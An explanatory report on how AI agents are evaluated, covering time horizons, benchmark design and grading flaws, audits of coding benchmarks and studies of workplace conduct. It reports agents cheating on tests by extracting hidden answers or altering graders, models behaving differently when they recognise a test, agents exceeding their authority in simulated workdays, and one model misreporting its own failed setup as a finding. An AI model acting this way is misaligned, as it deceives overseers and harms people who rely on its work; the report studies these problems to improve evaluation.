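METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. Long tasks have the most influence on the newest agents' time horizons, so these horizons, which are the most widely quoted, also depend the most on estimates of how long a person would take.

METR's calculation treats each human time as if it were exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler instead allowed for the small number of human attempts, the failures METR had dropped and the tasks with estimated times, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider.

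That 14% covers errors that partly cancel out, as when one task's time is too long and another's is too short. An error in the same direction on every task would change the horizons more. ErnestScribbler found that if the times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people's times on the same task, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. A five-hour horizon could then really be a little over two hours, or more than eleven. This calculation assumes an error of that size and doesn't show that METR's times contain one.

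METR's human times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably longer than an expert familiar with the work would need. But leaving out failed attempts probably makes them too short, because the people who gave up or got the answer wrong might have taken much longer to succeed. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

Constant errors of this kind hardly affect the trend. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The same reasoning applies to Moss's much larger correction. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take nearly two years at seven months per doubling and about one year at 3.6 months. Moss also estimates that the effect on forecasts is about a year or less. That may be tolerable for a forecaster, but whether the agent's horizon is two hours or eleven matters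 a great deal to someone deciding whether to hand over a five-hour job.

ErnestScribbler identified one possible error that could change the trend as well, but lacked the data to test it. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's times, while the times for easy tasks would be about right. The newest agents' horizons would then be too short relative to the older ones', and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. To settle this, METR would have to release more data about the people it timed.

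### When longer tasks aren't harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. This is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 agents, that could bend to fit the data but never slope downwards. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the curve was close to a straight line.

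A flexible curve can fit noise in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group with models fitted to the other four. They compared these predictions with those of a logistic curve that has the same slope for every agent, a version that mostly predicts better than METR's own. Their models did better on average on all 12 scores they used. The differences for most individual agents were too small to be sure of, and most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

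For those agents, the new estimates differ considerably from METR's, and some fall outside METR's intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent with a 15-minute horizon and one with a four-minute horizon differ little in success rate on tasks of any length, although comparing their horizons makes the first look almost four times as capable. Most of these agents date from the GPT-4 period, so the correction changes the middle of the historical chart more than its latest points.

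Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's trend. They also calculated each agent's ability directly from its results, without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these numbers to match METR's chart as closely as possible, the two sets were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how agents' abilities have grown, even where its minutes and hours give a misleading idea of how large an improvement is.

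The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond that. If agents found month-long tasks hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small improvement could raise their horizons from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply in that range, horizons could stall while agents continued to improve. METR moved into this range with its November update, so anyone who sees a sudden jump or pause in the chart would need to check the difficulty of the tasks before concluding that the pace of AI progress had changed.

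### Other kinds of work

The horizons above come from software and closely related work. In a follow-up study by Kwa and Cheng in July 2025, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with longer or shorter horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the difference were two orders of magnitude, an agent with a ten-hour horizon in software could have a six-minute horizon in another kind of work.

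In some domains, human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite Kwa and Cheng's finding that, on tests of understanding videos, the time people needed had little to do with whether models succeeded. A person may need a long time to watch a video even if the question about it is easy. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

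When human time predicts success so poorly, the logistic curve is nearly flat and the horizon means little. With a slope of 0.1 instead of GPT-5's 0.81, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of less than a hundredth of a second. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks in such a domain may still have a consistent order of difficulty, so it may be possible to measure agents against some property other than human time. They suggest that robotics may need such a measure.

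Software work inside AI companies can also differ greatly from METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI for research. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The companies' staff may also have set tasks that nobody could have completed. But an eight-hour horizon divided by 33 is about 15 minutes, and a manager who relied on the longer figure would leave the agent alone with work at which it often fails. Timing people and running the agent on a sample of the actual work would give a much safer estimate.

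## How multistep tests are built and graded

The designers of a benchmark have to choose the tasks, set up an environment for the agent, decide which tools and how much time it gets, and write a grader. A manager who tries an agent on a sample of real work has to make most of the same choices. A mistake in any of them can change a score by tens of percentage points, and auditors have found such mistakes in many of the best-known benchmarks.

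### Where the tasks come from

Test builders can save effort by taking tasks from work that people have already done. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, draws on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Such tasks are realistic and plentiful, but nobody wrote the reports as test questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often settle the details in long discussions, so the report, the accepted fix and the tests don't always match.

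Designers can also invent tasks. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on American healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment. A language model drafted the cases, and a person then worked through each one in simulated software to record a correct solution. Only 172 of the 523 tasks passed the team's checks, which included a requirement that every expected action follow from a written policy. After human review and a final selection, the team kept 75 tasks, which take a person 21 steps on average.

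### What the agent works in

The environment is everything the agent can look at or change during a run. In χ-Bench, it consists of 20 simulated healthcare apps, the records of 50 invented patients and a handbook of 1,290 documents. The agent can't take back a case after submitting it or passing it to the next role.

Some test environments also include simulated people. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on business tasks such as changing a hotel booking. A simulated customer opens with a fixed request and holds back other relevant facts until the agent asks for them. An agent that acts on the opening request alone may change the wrong booking.

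Every ThinkingBox run starts from the same data in its own isolated copy of the system. Otherwise, a refund from one run could still be in the database during the next, and an agent that did nothing might appear to have succeeded.

### Scaffold, budget and practice tasks

The same model can get different scores in different scaffolds. In χ-Bench, Kimi K2.6 completed 10.2% of tasks in a scaffold called OpenClaw and 15.1% in one from OpenAI. With only 75 tasks, though, the 95% intervals are wide (about 5–16% and 9–22%), so chance could explain the difference.

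A more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily perform better. In February, METR (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two of its own. METR's ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. Its Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has copies of the model rate them and carries out only the best. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, and with GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

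One reason may be that people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished a run by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply.

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run. They usually set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because an agent that keeps going costs money. If the limit is too low, an agent that was about to succeed counts as a failure. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens, then checked whether this was enough by calculating what the score would have been if every run had stopped earlier. In Claude Code, the score was still rising as the runs approached the limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

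Elicitation means adjusting an agent's scaffold and prompts to bring out its full ability. METR does this on practice tasks, called a development set. If evaluators adjusted a prompt on the scored tasks, they could add advice that helps only with those tasks. Anyone deploying an agent should test the set-up they plan to use, because a carefully adjusted one may score higher than the default settings.

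Outsiders often can't tell which set-up produced a published score. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, read eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks. None reported what it cost to run the models, and none fully identified the software environment. Ghaderi scored the papers alone, so another reader might judge some of them differently. Before publishing its own results, the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up by reproducing a score reported by OpenAI, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It also fixed faults it found in the software that ran the tests.

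### Ways to grade a run

A final-state check compares the environment after the run with what the task required. ThinkingBox grades its 507 business tasks mainly in this way. An agent fails if it leaves out a required change, makes a wrong one or makes an extra one, such as refunding the right order and also cancelling another. It may take any route that leads to the correct result. Each check *c* is either 1 (passed) or 0 (failed), and the grader multiplies them:

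verdict = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

A single zero makes the whole verdict zero.

Most coding benchmarks use unit tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check that it does what it should. SWE-bench has two groups of tests for each task. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. The second already passes and should still pass after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The agent can't see either group, and its code has to pass both.

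Grading letters, reports and care plans requires a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a language model applies. In χ-Bench, a judge model votes several times on whether the agent's work meets the rubric, and the majority decides. The agent must also pass a set of fixed checks on the records. A judge model can be wrong or inconsistent, so *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring how often the judge agrees with people, and with itself, before relying on it.

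Graders can also give partial credit for milestones, the intermediate results on the way to the goal. χ-Bench records a fractional score of this kind for diagnosis, but doesn't count it towards a pass.

The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing grading can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose a refund task has ten equally weighted steps, including confirming the customer's identity, checking that the item qualifies and paying the refund to the customer's card. The agent gets nine steps right but pays the money to someone else's card. It scores 90% with partial credit and zero with all-or-nothing grading.

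When a test is used to decide whether to trust an agent, a run that pays the wrong card should score zero, because the customer has no refund and the shop has lost the money. Averaging partial scores over many runs doesn't fix the problem. If each such run gets 90% for the steps done correctly, an agent that pays the wrong card on all of 100 runs averages 90%. An agent that completes 90 refunds perfectly and crashes at the start of the other ten has the same average, even though 90 of its customers get their money.

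Partial credit is more useful to developers, who can see how far an agent got and which step to work on. All-or-nothing grading also depends on a sensible list of requirements. If one of the ten checks were for a sympathetic tone, a correct refund with a curt message would count as a complete failure.

### Testing the test

Designers can check a grader by giving it runs that they already know should pass or fail. A reference run, in which a person or script completes the task properly, must pass. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. Deliberately wrong runs must fail, including ones that are almost right, such as a refund of the correct amount to the wrong customer.

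Zhu and colleagues tried the simplest wrong run, in which the agent does nothing, on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of its airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse and leave the database alone, so the grader checked that the database was unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed. These tasks made up 38% of the airline section, so the do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

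Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first, task validity, covers whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. For example, designers should clear data from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and show that an automatic solver can complete the task. The second, outcome validity, covers whether the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has completed the task. The third covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and known flaws.

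The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. The table lists some of the flaws the researchers measured.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents could overwrite the grader's tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
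| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Live websites had changed since release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's browser score 28 points too low |
| WebArena (web tasks) | Graders accepted some padded or empty answers | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |

Unusual patterns in trial runs can reveal flaws too. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites. The agents could reach the target server by a shortcut that should have been closed. In another part of CVE-Bench, the grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the command had run, which made scores about 32 points too high.

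Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an outage at the company that hosts the model. Evaluators should discard and repeat these runs. They should set the rule for this in advance, because looking for technical problems only among failed runs inflates the score. A run in which the agent crashes its own environment should count as a failure. If the grader makes an error, evaluators should rescore the run instead of repeating it. In its comparison of scaffolds, METR changed the verdicts on some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

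### What audits found in 2026

OpenAI tried to fix SWE-bench's problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, most commonly a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as the name of a function.

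Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the full 500, or 16%, would be flawed. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could account for most of the leading model's failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of these broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

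By then the best models were scoring 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Loose tests may explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

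Tests of agents that operate websites and desktop programs have similar problems. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In about two-thirds of these, the grader had rejected good work, and in the rest the task was broken. Qian looked only at failures, so the audit doesn't show how many passes were wrong.

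The software around a grader can also distort a comparison. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, investigated why a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below one with a scaffold built for an airline benchmark. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so only about half of its runs were graded and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining runs by the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. Publishing the share of runs that were graded would have exposed the error.

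*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. This would especially help buyers, who could see whether a supplier's lead disappears once the broken tasks are removed.

### When agents cheat

Agents can also exploit a faulty test. Reward hacking was a serious problem when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

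METR flags such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and its reviewers decide on the final score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considered its tasks unreliable.

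Cheating should count as failure when a test is used to decide whether to delegate work to an agent, since the agent hasn't done the task. But the resulting success rate may understate the model's capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

Rescoring works only if reviewers notice the cheating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that automatic detectors are too unreliable for this, and that designers should remove opportunities to cheat before anyone runs the test. They built BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for ways to cheat. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Many of the flaws let the agent alter something the grader relied on.

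These results show that cheating was possible, but they do not measure how often ordinary agents cheat. Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, which reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evaluators would still need to check for cheating, because a few undetected cases can greatly affect the results of a suite with few long tasks.

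### Leaked answers and agents that know it's a test

A model can also have seen the answers before the test, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, which may include a benchmark's tasks and their solutions. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the task's identification number.

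Leakage helps a model most when a task is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting, and it used that setting in its solution. An agent can't draw on such memories when it works on a company's private code, so it is likely to score lower there.

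Designers can reduce leakage by writing new tasks and keeping them private. If they publish tasks, they can put them behind a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the material and leave it out of training. These measures depend on developers filtering their data. SWE-Bench Pro had less leakage than its predecessor, and no model OpenAI tested could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

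While working on the task with the unmentioned setting, GPT-5.2 also wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had recognised that it was being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as typical of AI systems and adds that they do behave better during tests. A model that follows every rule in a test may therefore follow them less closely in real work. Capable models might also do worse on purpose, in which case a test would understate what they can do.

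GPT-5's offers of help to a nonexistent user suggest that models don't always recognise tests. METR is considering simulations that a model couldn't tell from real work, but doesn't know whether anyone can build them. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, from its written reasoning or internal activity. Another idea is for companies to track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

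## Passing the test and doing the job

An agent can pass a sound test without cheating and still produce work that the person who requested it would reject. A grader checks what its designer specified, such as whether a shop's refund reached the right card. The shop's owner also cares whether the agent promised the customer a discount on the next order or left messy account notes for the next clerk. An agent that did either would still pass if the grader didn't check for it.

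People who go from a test score to a decision to delegate usually leave most of the argument unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent passes the tests.
2. Work that passes the tests is good enough to use.
3. While doing the work, the agent keeps to what it has the authority to do.
4. The job is like the tests, with instructions as complete and results as easy to check.
5. The agent will do as well next time.

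Broken graders, leaked answers and cheating can undermine the score itself. The rest of the argument can fail even when the score is accurate.

Tests can also be stricter than the person delegating the work, as OpenAI found in its audits, so an agent can get a low score for usable work. But when someone is deciding whether to stop checking an agent, it is more dangerous for a test to pass work they would have rejected.

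### Code that works and code that people accept

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares automatic grading with a person's overall judgment of the same code. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly on how to test and properly submit its solutions. METR then picked one run per task at random and ran the reference tests on the code. Its staff also read each submission and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work.

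The agent's code often did what the task asked but wasn't easy to use as it stood. METR attributes this to gaps in the agent's own tests, code that broke formatting rules, and generally poor code quality. The study covered 18 tasks and one model, which is enough to show that automatic grading can overstate an agent's usefulness but too little to measure by how much.

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 fixes that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). Without knowing whether a person or a model had written a fix, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it or ask for changes.

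Such decisions vary from one reviewer to another, so METR included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, and METR scored the models relative to that figure. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, the model got an adjusted score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. The agents scored an average of 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by automatic scoring, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

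The maintainers rejected some fixes only because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the reported problem. A team might accept clumsy code, but a fault that the tests miss will reach users if nobody reads the code first.

The agents had one attempt, whereas a programmer normally gets comments and revises, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. But a single attempt fairly represents delegating a task without reviewing the result, because the agent gets no comments in that case either.

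The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the study can't show how often maintainers would accept the work of current agents. The later Claude models in the study did improve. Claude Opus 4 passed few more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved. Automatic scores rose about ten points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, which would mean a widening gap. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to four points a year, well within the margin of error.

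### Decisions that belong to someone else

Code review looks at the finished product, so it can miss what an agent did along the way. In many jobs, the worst mistakes are emails sent or promises made before there is any product to inspect. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how agents behave among colleagues.

The agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. It starts with a job title, an email address and a folder of the material that a new employee would get. Its inbox already contains work, and more arrives by email, chat and calendar. Across the 100 tasks, a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays 482 colleagues, each with their own role, authority and goals.

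Simulated colleagues could easily make such a test unfair, for instance by speaking up on some runs and not on others. In CoworkerBench, a colleague acts only when something the agent has sent or changed reaches them, or when the task's script requires it. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the model actually needs, so a model doesn't miss deadlines just because it is slow. The researchers discard any run in which a scripted event doesn't happen as written.

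The tasks include 566 checks. About 71% require the agent to do something, and the rest require it to refrain from doing something. The same DeepSeek model grades the checks, and a run passes only if it passes every check. The researchers validated each task with a reference run and about seven deliberately wrong runs.

In one task, the agent acts as the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show and an advertiser's slot. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, rebuilt the schedule and told the right people. It passed every check on one of its three runs. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to one. On one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

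The best agent in the study passed 68.2% of single runs, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, and solved 50.0% all three times, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%. On 32 of the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others. On half of those 32 tasks, the agent did something in a failed run that the task prohibited. Someone who had watched only a successful run would have had no warning of this. The ranking at the top is uncertain, since seven combinations of model and reasoning setting were too close to separate.

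Barres and colleagues divide the checks by what makes them difficult. An agent can pass a technical check on its own, with the material it has. An organisational check depends on the agent's relationship to other people, such as whose approval it needs. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. They passed 61.3% of the organisational checks that concern confidences and fair treatment of colleagues. On tasks with both kinds of check, the strongest agents had passed every technical check in 79% of their failed runs, so a grader that looked only at the technical work would have passed those runs.

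The agent often revealed a secret by mistake while declining to discuss it, because its hedging showed what the secret was.

Nine of the models ran at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting. The higher setting cut failures by 30% on checks that required an action, but by only 10% on checks that forbade one.

A model's general capability was also a poor guide to whether it would keep a confidence. Across 15 models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had a correlation of 0.30 with keeping confidences, which could be chance, and 0.87 with performance on all other checks, where 0 would mean no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. The stronger models kept more secrets, but their advantage was smaller than on the other checks. The top three combinations of model and setting failed 31.4% of the confidence checks and the bottom three failed 48.2%, compared with 8.3% and 28.2%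 of the other checks.

That result is based on 36 checks in 27 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the grading model less often on these checks than on others. When the researchers left out the four models they had used to select the tasks, and the successors of two of them, the difference between the two correlations was no longer statistically significant. The finding is a good reason to test discretion separately, but it is weaker evidence that discretion won't improve as models become more capable.

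The 50% figure isn't an estimate of how agents would do in an ordinary office, either, because the researchers started with 3,354 candidate tasks generated by coding agents and kept only those that at least one of four strong models had failed. They also chose technically easy work, so part of the gap between results on technical and organisational checks comes from the design. Still, agents that could do nearly all of the technical work regularly exceeded their authority while doing it, which is enough to show that good work doesn't imply proper conduct.

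A second model that reads the agent's records can miss such mistakes. The researchers gave five models 446 runs without the list of checks and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five flagged only 22–38% of the failed runs. The models read the television station's two bad days 30 times and approved of the agent's conduct every time. In 19 of those readings, the model described the unauthorised offer and judged it proper. One wrote that the slot was the agent's "to schedule". The models could read the emails, but they made the same mistake as the agent about who was allowed to decide. Someone who knows the organisation has to write down who may decide what before a model can check it.

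### Work without an answer key

A television station has rules about who approves an offer, but in research, planning and design, often nobody can specify a good result in advance. Progress in work that software can check may not carry over to these jobs. Epoch AI found that a recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A rising coding score is therefore weak evidence that agents are getting better at choosing what to research.

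In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it misjudged which measures of success to concentrate on and which information mattered most. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) considered the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but again saw limits, thinking it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

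The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers work that depends on judgment, including designing new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to METR, for example because it measures something METR already tests well.

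In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used similar material in September, when it included a set of rated conceptual arguments among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). This weakness matters beyond philosophy because many graders of reports and essays are language models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at work the company's own staff needed done and describes coding agents' performance in AI research as uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model.

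OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, which Newsroom America describes as easier and more verifiable. Under the time-horizon formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would complete about 89% of three-hour tasks like METR's, almost twice OpenAI's 46%. This rough comparison assumes that OpenAI's hours are human time and that its agents had horizons of about a working week.

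People disagree about how to interpret the difference. OpenAI's employees may give agents harder problems than a person would normally solve in that time, or may leave out background that a colleague would know. The employees would be partly at fault for leaving it out, but people normally omit some background when they delegate work, and an agent that needs complete instructions can't be relied on in an office where people seldom write them.

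Epoch AI tried something similar with its own jobs, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

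Meeting 65% of the criteria can be worth much less than doing 65% of the job, as one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have believed something false, and finding the error would have required checking the experiment's set-up.

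By November, Epoch had tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its own capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither they nor the four other models in the comparison met the employee standard. But Epoch removes a task from the set once an agent can do it. It had already dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing solved tasks will always make agents look unready for the work that remains, however much other work they have taken over.

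### People fail these tests too

In defense of agents, no employee would get a perfect score either. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written fixes. In CoworkerBench, 54 professionals took the agent's place for simulated workdays. Those who worked alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed every check on only 6.2% of their workdays. Working with an AI assistant raised the share of checks met by about 20 percentage points.

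The researchers graded people and agents by the same checks on 27 tasks. On most of these workdays, the person had an AI assistant. The average agent scored 26 points higher than the people on technical checks and 21 points higher on organisational checks other than discretion. It scored only one point higher on discretion and fairness, which is too small to distinguish from no difference.

The comparison put the people at a disadvantage. They were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, while the agent could read as much as it liked in a 30-second turn. They explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said that in their own jobs they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them. For example, someone who has worked at a television station for a year knows who approves replacement slots. The scores are a better guide to how an agent compares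 with a rushed newcomer than with an experienced employee.

Even so, the reply is a fair objection to anyone who demands perfection only from agents. A manager choosing between an agent and a new hire should judge both on the same work. But companies rarely let new hires commit them to a deal on their first day without asking anyone. If agents and new hires are about equally discreet, this suggests giving an agent the same authority as a new hire, however much better it is at technical work.

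Defenders can also point out that the gaps are closing. Later Claude models wrote code that maintainers liked better, METR's staff now rate the best evaluation designs close to the required standard, and Epoch has partly automated its basic charts. That progress is hard to measure when experts have to grade the work. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish.

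Epoch's use of an agent to make charts is a more useful precedent for a manager than any general trend. Its staff knew what they wanted from a chart, tried the agent on that job and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. They still say it succeeds "most of the time", and that average doesn't help a reader who gets one of the failed charts.

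## Succeeding once, usually and every time

An agent that usually makes an acceptable chart may always fail on the same few kinds of chart, or it may occasionally fail on any kind. The steady and erratic agents described earlier differ in the same way. Suppose they both score 50% and attempt every task three times. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks, so it solves 50% at least once and 50% all three times. The erratic agent has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt, so on average it solves 87.5% at least once but only 12.5% all three times.

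### Three measures

Let *p* be the chance that an agent solves a particular task on a single run. If one run doesn't affect the next, then for that task:

pass@1 = *p*

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent fails a task under pass@k only if all *k* runs fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is its chance of success on a single run. It passes under pass^k only if all *k* runs succeed. A task suite's score is the average over its tasks. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k falls towards the share on which it never fails.

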